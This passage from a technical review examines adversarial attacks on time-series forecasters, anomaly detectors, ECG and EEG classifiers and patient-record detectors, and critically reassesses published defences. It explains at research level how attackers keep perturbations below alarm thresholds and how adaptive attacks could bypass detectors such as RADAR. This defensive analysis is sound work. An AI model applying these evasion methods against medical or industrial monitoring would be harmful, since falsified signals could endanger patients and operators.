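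Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing the gradients inside the network during training, which was generally less effective. Against the weakest FGSM attack on the hard-disk model, both versions left a higher error (0.125 and 0.142) than no defence (0.124).

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, report a gain of up to 10%, again over an unusual baseline. They studied Spacetime, a forecaster built from state-space models, which carry an internal state forward by a linear rule at each step. Their attacker has no fixed budget and may make any change that does not trigger the detector, so the attack runs PGD until the detector would respond and then goes back one step. The defence continues training the forecaster on these examples.

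On one customer's electricity use, the trained model had an error of 0.35 per unit of perturbation, compared with 0.39 for a model that had also been adversarially trained, but with an ordinary limit on the size of the change. The gap is 8.6% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Total error was higher for the model with the lower ratio, 225 against 154, because the detector let through a larger attack. If error grows more slowly than the attack, dividing by the attack's size favours the model that faced the larger attack.

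Anand and Pappas do compare trained models with undefended ones on three other data sets. The table gives the mean absolute error in each data set's own units.

| Data | Undefended: clean, attacked | Trained: clean, attacked | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121, 0.0692 | 0.0127, 0.0655 | 0.057 → 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.62, 12.06 | 7.35, 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
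| US births | 379.1, 380.3 | 366.1, 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

Training lowered the error under attack by 5%, 16% and 3%. The river-flow model improved the most, even though the attack adds almost twice as much error to it as before, because its forecasts without an attack became more accurate.

The same paper also analyses theoretically which forecasters are easy to disturb. Without the network's nonlinear parts, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the input, and the worst perturbation of size 1 changes it by the largest singular value of $H$. That value can grow exponentially with the length of the history if the internal state amplifies what it carries forward. A disturbance that grows by 5% a step is 60 times as large after 84 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% a step has almost disappeared. A designer can check for this amplification before running any attack.

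### Rotating among models

A moving-target defence keeps several versions of a model and picks among them at random for each prediction, so an attacker cannot tune a perturbation to one fixed network. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this defence to Transformers that forecast weather, electricity load and household appliances' energy use. It copies a trained network many times, adds random noise to one part of each copy, such as its attention layers, and then trains the copies on adversarial examples. Each forecast is the average of the forecasts from a random selection of copies. The comparison defence adds noise to every part of the network but is otherwise the same.

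MorphStrata's best result is on the appliance data, where BIM with a budget of 0.5 raised the undefended model's RMSE to 3.865, while MorphStrata's stayed at 0.079, which is 98% lower. But the comparison defence also stayed at 0.079, so adding noise to one part at a time made almost no difference. On the weather data, under FGSM with the same budget, MorphStrata's error was 0.303, nearly twice the undefended model's 0.159, while the comparison defence's was 0.072.

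It is also unclear whether rotation contributed much. The study does not test a single model with adversarial training, and that training alone might account for most of the gain. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a separate pool for each attack (FGSM, BIM and PGD) and tested it on that same attack, an advantage no real defender has. They leave adaptive attacks to future work, although they describe the threat as an attacker who optimises against the whole pool.

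The FGSM results are even weaker evidence. The version of FGSM used first adds random noise up to the full budget and then takes a gradient step of only 0.02. With a budget of 0.5, it mostly tests tolerance to noise, and on the appliance data it barely raised the undefended model's error. A budget of 0.5 is also half the range of the data, a change any operator would notice. Training the whole pool took 6 to 91 times as long as training one undefended model.

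### Pretrained forecasters

Some recent forecasters are trained once on a large collection of series and then applied to new data without further training. Many have public weights, so an attacker can run white-box attacks on an exact copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite *Are Time Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that better forecasting accuracy does not bring adversarial robustness. Anand and Pappas cite a 2024 study of attacks on forecasters built on large language models, which use only queries, without gradients.

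Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested a different kind of robustness. Their benchmark damages the input in ways that resemble equipment failures and leaves the true future unchanged. There are four types of fault:

- a short spike or drift whose timing is also distorted
- related series that stop moving together as they normally do
- a change of trend or rhythm, with readings missing around the change
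- a faulty sensor whose error spreads to other series

The experiments covered 21 forecasters, including the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, on six energy and weather data sets. The first two types of fault did little harm, raising no model's median error by more than 18%. Every tenfold or greater increase in error came from the other two types. Averaged over all tests, the three pretrained models did worst, with error growing 555-fold for TimesFM, 513-fold for Chronos and 366-fold for Moirai.

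However, a few extreme cases dominate the averages, so Zhao and colleagues also rank the models by median degradation, which changes the order. On that measure the three come 18th, 17th and 10th, and iTransformer, a model trained on each data set, comes last. On clean data, TimesFM is the second most accurate model, but Chronos and Moirai come 11th and 13th.

These faults are also large. A forecaster that repeats the last value has an error about 100 times as high under the faults, so the damaged history often ends far from the true series. Any model that follows recent values closely will then fail. An LSTM's error rose by only 7%, perhaps because it follows recent values less closely, and its error on clean data was well above that of the best models.

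TS-Fault places faults where they are likely to matter but does not optimise them against the model under test, so its results do not measure resistance to an attacker. LSTMs ranked second for robustness in TS-Fault, yet Krishan and colleagues used the BIM attack to make an LSTM's error six times as high. A pretrained forecaster could likewise fail when a sensor breaks but resist small adversarial perturbations, or the reverse.

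### Evading the alarm

Most anomaly detectors compute a score for each stretch of data and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The score may measure how badly a network reconstructs the data or how far the data depart from a forecast. If the threshold is 1 and a failing pump scores 1.3, an attacker who lowers the score by 0.3 hides the failure. The attacker can also raise the scores of normal data, and repeated false alarms may lead staff to ignore a real one.

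Work published in 2022 reports that FGSM and PGD attacks can reduce the performance of some time-series detectors towards zero. Anand and Pappas also cite a 2020 study by Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues of attacks on LSTM-based intrusion detection for industrial control systems. Adversarial training is harder to apply to detectors than to classifiers, because many detectors learn from normal data only. To train a detector against attacks that hide anomalies, a developer needs real anomalies to alter, and these are usually rare. Certificates for anomaly detection don't require attack examples.

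Anand and Pappas tested how much an alarm limits an attacker who knows its threshold. One of their detectors is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the data and reconstructs them, set to give four or five false alarms a month. The other measures the distance between the forecast and the true values and gives two or three false alarms a year. After training, attacks that evaded the autoencoder caused a mean absolute error of 225, compared with 108 for those that evaded the other detector. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because the error per unit of perturbation is lower, but an operator using it would have had roughly 20 times as many false alarms and twice the error as with the other detector.

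The lower figure follows largely from the threshold. In their algorithm, the distance detector compares the whole 12-hour forecast with the true values and allows a Euclidean distance of up to 400. With any model, a forecast within that limit cannot have a mean absolute error above $400/\sqrt{12}$, or about 115. Such a detector also needs the true values, which may arrive after the operator has acted on the forecast.

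The paper also describes an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. It multiplies the recent readings by a factor chosen to bring the forecast just inside the detector's limit. Against undefended models, it caused more error than PGD on all three further data sets, for example 922 compared with 380 on US births. The attacker still needs the threshold and an estimate of the true future values, which is also an unrealistic assumption. The larger errors suggest that the PGD attack used to train the defence was weak. Anand and Pappas do not report how the adversarially trained models perform against the stronger attack on those three data sets.

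## Experiments on heart and brain signals

Most published defences for clinical time series concern heart traces (ECG) and brain recordings (EEG). Adversarial training has the best evidence here too, and designs that build in knowledge of the heartbeat have not yet matched it. Some of the most impressive published figures don't measure accuracy under attack, or come from attacks that clearly failed.

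### Limiting sensitivity inside an ECG network

A small change to a heart trace can grow as it passes through a network's layers. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) designed a network called CASLCNet to limit that growth.

A convolutional network computes many channels, each responding to one learned pattern. When the researchers attacked an ordinary network, the altered traces produced stronger responses and activated channels that clean traces rarely activate. CASLCNet therefore includes a small auxiliary classifier that learns how much each channel matters for each diagnosis. During training, the network multiplies every channel by its weight for the true diagnosis. After training, the true diagnosis is unknown, so the network uses the weights for the diagnosis that the auxiliary classifier predicts.

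The final layers consist of distance neurons, which compare the features $x$ with stored values $w$ and output the largest difference plus a constant:

$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b .$$

With features (1, 4, 2), stored values (0, 1, 2) and $b = 0$, the output is 3. If an attack moves each feature by at most 0.1, the output stays between 2.9 and 3.1, however many features there are. But this limit applies only to the final layers. The convolutional layers before them can still turn a small change in the trace into a large change in the features, so the design gives no certificate for the whole network. Chen, Si and colleagues also trained the network with MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong.

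They tested CASLCNet on 109,446 single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection and 6,400 recordings from CPSC2018, a 12-lead collection with nine classes. The abstract gives robust scores of 91.03% and 83.01% under PGD, but these are not accuracies under attack. The paper defines the score as clean accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy over a range of budgets. The published values actually match the square root of that product, with budgets up to 0.1. For MIT-BIH this is

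$$\sqrt{0.9244 \times 0.8964} \approx 0.910 .$$

The paper gives 0.3 as the largest budget for MIT-BIH. Including budgets up to 0.3 would lower the score to about 78%, because accuracy falls to 53.28% at 0.2 and 23.24% at 0.3.

The PGD test on CPSC2018 is doubtful. With a budget of 0.01, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 84.89%, the same as on clean data. Within the same budget, MI-FGSM, a many-step version of FGSM with momentum, lowered accuracy to 61.33%, while one-step FGSM raised it to 86.67%. Even with ten times the budget, PGD only lowered accuracy to 74.67%, so it missed adversarial examples that the closely related MI-FGSM found within the smaller budget.

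Gradient masking would explain this. The network's choice of channel weights is a hard switch with no usable gradient, and each distance neuron passes the gradient to only one of its inputs. Attacking a smoothed version of both parts would test this explanation. The MIT-BIH results look more credible because PGD did more damage there than FGSM or MI-FGSM at the same budget.

The doubt also affects the comparison with noise-to-signal regularisation, a method by Ma and colleagues that adds a training penalty to reduce the effect of noise relative to the signal. On MIT-BIH, its composite score under PGD was 88.64%, close to CASLCNet's 91.03%. On CPSC2018, the gap between the two methods was 36 points under PGD but only 4 points under the smooth attack of Han and colleagues. The 4-point gap is probably the better estimate of how much the methods differ.

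### Ensembles whose members fail differently

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data, so averaging several networks may give little protection. Wiedeman and Wang, in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to make three networks rely on different features. Their method works as follows:

1. Train one network normally and save its final features for every training recording.
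2. While training the next network, fit a linear regression between its features and the saved ones.
3. Add a penalty of $-\log(1 - R^2)$ to the loss, where $R^2$ is the share of variation that the regression explains.
4. Train the third network in the same way, averaging the penalty over both earlier networks.

The penalty is 2.30 for an $R^2$ of 0.9 but only 0.11 for an $R^2$ of 0.1, so training most strongly discourages networks that nearly duplicate each other. The penalty added about 10 minutes to each network's training time of roughly 350 minutes. Wiedeman and Wang also tried filtering the input so that two of the networks received different frequency bands.

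PGD and the smooth attack targeted the ensemble by switching to a different network at every step. Each attack ran for only 20 steps, so each network supplied just six or seven gradients, and a longer attack might lower accuracy further. The table shows accuracy in per cent on PhysioNet 2017, with attack budgets in the units of the scaled signal.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, 10 | PGD, 50 | PGD, 100 | Smooth, 50 |
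|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 66.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 68.2 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Decorrelated, with separate frequency bands | 85.6 | 59.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 78.6 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 59.2 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 23.7 | 62.4 |

Decorrelation alone barely helps, and most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Adding decorrelation to adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points and improves robustness mainly against large perturbations. The training examples used a perturbation budget of 10, so the gains at budgets of 50 and 100 show that the robustness extends beyond the perturbations used in training.

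Clean accuracy fell much further on CPSC2018, which has 12 leads and nine classes. Adversarial training lowered it from 80.28% to 58.37%, and combined with decorrelation it raised accuracy under PGD from 13.46% to 33.96% at a budget of 0.05. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that trade-off. The published figures for plain adversarial training on this data set are identical under the jagged and smooth attacks at all four budgets, so one set is probably a copying error.

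Wiedeman and Wang's main claim concerns uncertainty. If the model can recognise doubtful cases, it can refer them to a clinician. Their measure rises when the networks disagree:

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the set of probabilities from network $k$ and $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction. The measure is 0 if all three networks are certain of the same diagnosis and about 1.10 if each is certain of a different one.

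The ensemble with decorrelation and separate frequency bands was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain in 67.72% of cases under PGD at a budget of 50, compared with 17.49% for the ordinary ensemble. These figures are averages over all possible thresholds for "certain". The decorrelated ensemble's accuracy was only 5.63%, so nearly all of those cases were wrong predictions flagged as uncertain. This ensemble would be useful only if clinicians had time to read the flagged traces.

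The attack was also an easy test of the uncertainty measure. It pushed each network away from the true diagnosis without specifying a wrong one, so the networks could make different errors, and their disagreement would reveal the attack. An informed attacker would push all three networks towards the same wrong diagnosis, which would lower the measured uncertainty. The results don't show that the ensemble can flag deliberate attacks, because this kind of attack wasn't tested.

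### Separating the heartbeat from its background

Each normal heartbeat appears in an ECG as a small P wave, a sharp QRS complex and a rounded T wave. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that networks are easy to fool because they rely partly on features outside these waves. CPR uses two encoders, one for the diagnostic waveform and one for the background, and a mask that marks where the waves are.

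During training, a decoder must rebuild the waves from both codes and rebuild the rest of the trace from the background code alone. The waveform code should stay the same when the method joins it to another recording's background code, decodes the result and encodes it again. The waveform code should also change little under a one-step attack, so CPR includes a mild form of adversarial training.

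Jia and Liao tested CPR on PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Clean | Under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoising method | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

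Adversarial training did best, with almost no loss on clean data, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of attack used in the test. Jia and Liao object to how much computation the training takes, but the trained model, like CPR, needs only one pass per recording. CPR's speed advantage at the bedside is therefore only over randomised smoothing, which has to process many noisy copies of each recording.

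The abstract claims that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing. Both methods score 0.632 under one attack, but such scores don't certify robustness. The paper doesn't state the attack budget for these scores, and it reports no attack designed against CPR, such as one that directly targets the waveform code.

CPR includes a proof that its waveform encoder ignores changes outside the mask, but the proof does not cover changes to the waves themselves, where a smooth attack can place its perturbation. The proof also assumes a linear encoder with separate weights for wave and background positions. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so setting them to zero to ignore the background would also remove the waves.

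The ablation study raises further doubt about the role of the mask. Under attack, a standard network scored 0.532 without any defence and 0.533 with the mask added. A simpler two-encoder model scored 0.608 and the full CPR model scored 0.613, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing the consistency rule lowered the score to 0.273, far below the undefended network. The separation into two codes may help, but there is little evidence that knowing where the waves are does.

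### Does physiological structure help the defender?

Heart signals follow rules that don't apply to photographs, and a defender can use some of these rules to detect attacks. In a standard 12-lead ECG, for example, lead III always equals lead II minus lead I. If lead I is 0.5 millivolts and lead II is 1.2, lead III must be 0.7. An attack that shifts these leads independently produces a recording that electrodes could not, and a simple check would detect it.

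But an attacker who knows about the check can alter leads I and II and recalculate the four leads that software derives from them. The attacker can still change eight of the twelve leads freely, so the rule limits the attack without preventing it. Most ECG models also rescale each lead separately, after which the rule no longer holds, so the check has to come before rescaling.

Smooth attacks are harder to filter out. In the CPR experiments, median smoothing barely helped, and the denoising method did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao attribute this to smooth perturbations that remain after cleaning.

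Adversarially trained models resist the smooth attack better. The ensemble that Wiedeman and Wang trained on jagged PGD examples kept 59.2% accuracy under the smooth attack at a budget of 50 and 53.3% under PGD. On MIT-BIH, CASLCNet kept 78.17% under the smooth attack at a budget of 0.3 but only 23.24% under PGD. This fits the earlier observation that blurring a perturbation keeps it within the same limit. Smoothness therefore helps an attacker mainly against filters and human readers, and defenders can counter it without a model of the heartbeat.

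An attacker can also make a perturbation resemble real ECG waves, rather than just keeping it smooth. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, computed a single perturbation to add to any patient's trace. Perturbations limited to about 10 microvolts failed because heartbeats differ too much between people. SCAR instead makes larger changes shaped like real ECG features, which are meant to mislead clinicians as well as models. If the forged trace truly shows signs of the wrong disease, it is no longer an adversarial example, and the remedy is to check where the recording came from. Jia and Liao also use the forged traces for adversarial training.

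Structure may be more useful for creating training data than for blocking attacks. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect weak heart pumping in children when a hospital has few labelled recordings. They adapted a pretrained image autoencoder to ECGs, perturbed the encoded recordings and decoded them. The results should look more like real traces than recordings perturbed directly. They then trained the classifier on perturbed versions of the 30% of recordings it was least certain about.

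Their goal was accuracy on ordinary recordings, and they report competitive performance with 10% of the training data, which is not evidence of resistance to an attacker. The perturbations were probably small, since 20 steps of 0.001 can move each value by at most 0.02 from its starting point, far below the stated limit of 0.5. The published attack formula subtracts the similarity between the altered and original traces, so maximising it favours dissimilar traces, the opposite of what they intended. The code may not contain this error, but anyone reusing the method should check.

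### Aligning brain recordings before adversarial training

A brain-computer interface (BCI) translates EEG into commands for a device. In motor imagery systems, the user imagines moving a hand or foot. In other systems, the user watches symbols flash, and the software detects the brain's response to the one they want to select, which lets people who cannot speak spell out words. According to *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (Chen, Wang and Wu, 2024), Meng and colleagues found in a 2023 benchmark of defences for these systems that robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

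Chen, Wang and Wu suspected that differences between sessions were partly to blame, since the strength and pattern of EEG signals change from day to day and from person to person. ABAT removes some of these differences before adversarial training starts. For $N$ recordings $X_n$ from one session, each a table of channels by time points, it calculates

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_n .$$

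With a single channel, this only rescales the signal. If the squared readings in each recording add up to 400 on average, the method divides every reading by 20. With many channels, it also removes the average correlation between electrodes.

The experiments covered five data sets with 97 people in all and three kinds of convolutional network. The next table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of one of these networks, EEGNet, on a four-class motor imagery task with nine people. Budgets are fractions of the signal's standard deviation, and the number after each method is the budget used in training.

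| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.03 | AutoAttack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaligned | 60.8 | 35.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial 0.01, unaligned | 56.0 | 48.3 | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary, aligned | 69.8 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| ABAT 0.01 | 73.3 | 66.8 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| ABAT 0.03 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 58.7 | 49.3 |
| ABAT 0.05 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 53.0 |

Among the aligned models, ABAT with a moderate budget improved both clean and robust accuracy, which is unusual. Clean accuracy rose on the other motor imagery tasks too. PGD and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, gave almost the same results on these models, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. However, one of AutoAttack's losses requires at least three classes. Three of the five data sets have only two, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

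Comparisons between aligned and unaligned models are less reliable, because Chen, Wang and Wu added the perturbation after alignment. If the signals from two neighbouring electrodes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the scaled difference between them, $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Raising one signal by 0.05 and lowering the other by the same amount moves this difference by 0.07, half its standard deviation. Alignment rescales the difference to a standard deviation of 1, so the same perturbation added afterwards moves it by only 7% of its standard deviation.

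A real attacker would usually alter the signal before alignment, so part of the apparent benefit may come from testing against a weaker attack. Alignment can also reduce robustness. On a six-class task, alignment without adversarial training lowered EEGNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.61% to 9.21% with perturbations limited to 0.01.

Live use adds another weakness. A live system has to update the average it uses for alignment as recordings arrive, so an attacker's altered recordings would also affect the alignment of later, unaltered ones. The robustness tests instead aligned each session using all its recordings. Chen, Wang and Wu tested the live version for accuracy on unaltered recordings, but not under attack.

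They also pretrained networks on other people's recordings before adapting them to the user. With alignment, this raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the larger perturbations, while ABAT improved both. Developers who start from a pretrained EEG model should therefore test its robustness again after adapting it.

### Defending a new user's BCI

ABAT's main experiments assume that the developer already has labelled recordings from the user. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) removed that requirement. It uses federated learning, in which each person's recordings stay on a local device and only the model's parameters go to a central server.

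The method combines three techniques. The network rescales its internal values using the current batch of recordings, which reduces differences between people. Each device trains on adversarial examples generated with FGSM. Training also perturbs the network's weights in the direction that most increases the loss, which favours weights that still work well after small changes.

For each person in a data set, the researchers trained on everyone else and tested on that person. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for six-class motor imagery and for detecting responses to a target stimulus, with ten people in each task.

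| Version | Imagery: clean | White-box | Black-box | Target: clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAFE techniques | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Batch rescaling only | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| Batch rescaling and FGSM training | 40.7 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 |
| All three techniques | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

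FGSM training provides most of the white-box gain on the imagery task. The black-box gain comes almost entirely from batch rescaling, which is not designed as a defence. With rescaling, the model's output for one recording depends on the other seven in its batch. A black-box attack uses changes in the output between queries to guide its search, so this dependence could disrupt the search without removing any adversarial examples. Repeating the attack with the other seven recordings held fixed would test this explanation.

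Batch rescaling would also require a live BCI to wait for eight recordings or reuse old ones, and an attacker who alters one recording could affect the predictions for the others in the batch.

Detectors for EEG have received less attention. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) compares several existing detection methods and reports that no earlier study had done so for BCIs. Jia, Chen and Wu cite later work by Gunawardena and colleagues that combines a detector with adversarial training and improves resistance to black-box attacks.

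### When accuracy rises under attack

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, June 2026) proposes a small network that classifies EEG from spectrograms, images that show how the signal's frequencies change over time. The paper reports an average accuracy of 99.97% under FGSM with budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Yet the network's clean accuracy is 88.21%, and the same table also gives 73.02% "after attack".

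The attack raises accuracy by 12 points, so it has failed. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy also rises in all three comparison networks. DeepConvNet goes from 47.66% on clean data to 99.44%, EEGNet from 42.35% to 50.76%, and SleepEEGNet from 24.91%, about chance level for four classes, to 44.66%.

One possible explanation is that the networks learned to infer the true label from the perturbation. FGSM uses the true label to compute the direction of the perturbation, so the altered image can contain traces of that label. A network trained on such images may recognise these traces instead of the brain activity. One figure caption refers to a "robust model", which suggests that the researchers did train on some altered images, although they leave adversarial training to future work.

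Averaging predictions may also have inflated the results. Chowdhury and Hossain split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out a different part, and averaged the models' predictions. If they tested the average on the same data, each test recording had been used to train nine of the ten models. They attribute the high scores to spectrograms, consistent training and averaging, but these should raise clean accuracy too.

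The paper describes PGD but gives results only for FGSM. It also cites Feng and colleagues' sparse attack on EEG, which changes 5% of the data and lowers accuracy by 77.02% on average. ABAT and SAFE have not been tested against that kind of attack either, because their designers limited the change to each value and not the number of values changed.

### Patients, hospitals and independent tests

The table below gives one result per data set. Arrows go from the undefended model's result to the defended model's, and single figures are for the defended model. "Shared people" means that the same person's recordings appear in both training and test data.

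| Defence | Data | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Attack | Shared people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASLCNet | MIT-BIH, 109,446 heartbeats | 0.1 | 92.4% | 85.3% | PGD | Not stated |
| CASLCNet | CPSC2018, 6,400 recordings | 0.01 | 84.9% | 61.3% | MI-FGSM | Not stated |
| Decorrelated, adversarially trained ensemble | PhysioNet 2017, 8,528 recordings | 50 | 83.8% → 80.1% | 2.8% → 58.6% | PGD fitted to the ensemble | Not stated |
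| CPR | PTB-XL | Not stated | F1 0.796 → 0.793 | F1 0.532 → 0.632 | Smooth | No, in the standard split |
| ABAT, with alignment in both models | Four-class imagery, 9 people | 0.03 standard deviations | 69.8% → 70.7% | 34.5% → 58.7% | AutoAttack | Yes, on different days |
| SAFE | Six-class imagery, 10 people | 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations | 35.5% → 41.9% | 10.3% → 27.8% | Average of FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack | No |
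| Small spectrogram network | Two sets, 9 and 15 people | 0.1 to 0.5 of the value range | 88.2% | 99.9% to 100% | FGSM | Yes |

Overlap between the people in the training and test data matters because a network can learn patterns specific to one person's heart or brain signals. This is especially easy with individual heartbeats, since one person can contribute thousands of similar beats. In a rough comparison from two of the BCI studies, an aligned EEGNet without a defence reached 69.79% on the four-class imagery data for people it had trained on and 50.84% for new people. On the six-class data it did better on new people, with 38.85% against 32.71%, probably because each person supplied little training data and pooling other people's recordings helped.

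Accuracy can also vary more between people than a defence improves it. SAFE's clean accuracy on the six-class task ranged from 23.83% for one person to 58.25% for another. With ten people, one unusual participant can shift the average by several points.

Only the ensemble study adapted its attack to the structure of the defence, and that attack did not target the uncertainty measure. PGD comes close to an adaptive attack on ABAT, but the tests bypassed alignment. Independent checks are also scarce. Dongrui Wu co-wrote ABAT, SAFE and the benchmark by Meng and colleagues, and Jia and Liao wrote both CPR and SCAR.

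CPR is the only defence here that was trained on one ECG collection and attacked on another. Its designers trained models on PTB-XL and tested them, without further training, on Chapman-Shaoxing, a collection with more than 10,000 patients. Under attack, CPR scored 0.437 and the undefended model 0.392, so some of the benefit carried over. But CPR's score without an attack fell from 0.793 on PTB-XL to 0.541 on Chapman-Shaoxing. This loss of 0.252 is a larger drop than the 0.161 it lost to the smooth attack on PTB-XL.

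Yang and colleagues used recordings from 70,226 patients, by far the most in these studies, but all from one children's hospital. They imitated a smaller hospital by drawing a random tenth of the training data. This sample still came from the same patients, machines and staff, so it tests the effect of having less data but not of moving to a different hospital.

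## Experiments on patient records and bedside monitoring

Researchers who defend models of patient records have mostly built detectors, and several of these catch most of the attacks in the researchers' own tests. But those attacks were designed to evade only part of the detector or none of it. And in a hospital where attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false.

### Three tests on a reconstructed record

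In *RADAR* (2020), Wang, Tang and colleagues presented what they called the first defence for health records collected over time. They adapted MagNet, an image defence built on an autoencoder. An autoencoder trained only on normal inputs, without any examples of attacks, should reconstruct normal inputs well and altered ones badly.

RADAR's autoencoder reads a record both forwards and backwards through LSTM layers and compresses it into two short lists of 16 and 32 numbers. A long hospital stay doesn't fit well into so few numbers, so an attention mechanism also lets the decoder look back at individual time steps. For a record $x$, the result is a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the prediction model assigns to the original record and $\hat{p}$ those it assigns to the reconstruction. RADAR applies three tests:

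1. **Reconstruction error** is the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.
2. **Change in prediction** is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $\hat{p}$, which is zero when the two agree.
3. **Uncertainty after reconstruction** is the entropy of $\hat{p}$, which is highest when the model can't choose between the classes.

The last two are

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, m), \quad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + \hat{p}), \qquad H = -\sum_i \hat{p}_i \log \hat{p}_i .$$

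Suppose an attacker alters the record of a dying patient so that the model predicts survival with 95% confidence. The autoencoder removes part of the alteration, and the predicted probability of survival falls to 45%. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.17, and the entropy is 0.688, just below the maximum of 0.693 for two classes. For a clean record whose predicted survival moves from 95% to 93%, the divergence is 0.001 and the entropy is 0.25. RADAR raises an alarm if any one of the three values exceeds its threshold.

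Wang and colleagues used the tables of 19 variables over 48 hours that Sun and colleagues had prepared from MIMIC-III. Of the 33,521 patients, 3,177 died. The prediction model was a single-layer LSTM with an accuracy of 89.4%, slightly below the 90.5% that a model would achieve by always predicting survival. The F1 score of 0.603 is a better measure of the model's performance.

With thresholds that let 95% of clean records pass, RADAR detected more than 90% of the adversarial examples. This was mostly due to the uncertainty test, which MagNet lacks. MagNet's two tests did much worse on their own.

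### What the detection rate depends on

RADAR detects large perturbations more easily than small ones. Wang and colleagues ran each attack until the perturbation passed a set size, testing five sizes from 0.5 to 1.5. These sizes are probably totals over the whole record, because each value lies between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would stop as soon as the prediction changes. In a separate experiment, the two strongest attacks changed the prediction with average total perturbations of 0.52 and 0.79, near the lower end of the range, where detection is weakest.

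Those two attacks are the study's "enhanced" versions, which Wang and colleagues designed to produce more realistic records. They add a term that rewards a high value of $N(x \mid x', I)$, the density at the original record $x$ of a bell curve centred on the altered record $x'$. With the identity matrix $I$ as its covariance, this density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|_2^2\right),$$

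so it depends only on the Euclidean distance between the two records. The term is therefore another penalty on the size of the change. It contains no information about what other patients' records look like. One of the two enhanced attacks even moved the altered records slightly further from the clean ones as a group, by the paper's own measure (0.811 compared with 0.736).

The autoencoder and the LSTM are both differentiable, so an adaptive attacker with full knowledge could follow gradients through them to find a record whose reconstruction also leads to a confident wrong prediction. Such a record would have low divergence and low entropy, making it detectable only by its reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues didn't run this attack, so their results provide little evidence of how RADAR would perform against an attacker who knows it is in place.

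The accuracy figures can also mislead, because when RADAR flags a record, the system reverses the prediction from survival to death or from death to survival. Suppose an attack makes the model wrong on all of 1,000 records and RADAR flags 930 of them. Reversing those predictions gives an accuracy of 93%. This is the detection rate, although it appears to improve on the model's 89.4% accuracy on clean data. Reversing predictions works only with two classes, because with three or more there is no single opposite answer.

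Automatic reversal also creates a new weakness. An attacker can make a record look odd enough to set off an alarm while leaving the prediction correct, and the system then reverses the prediction and makes it wrong. A hospital that used RADAR would do better to send flagged records to a person.

### Few real attacks among many alarms

A detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% sound acceptable until one considers how rare attacks are likely to be. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records have been tampered with. The detector finds 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean records, or 4,995. Of 5,085 alarms in all, only 1.8% are real:

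$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.018 .$$

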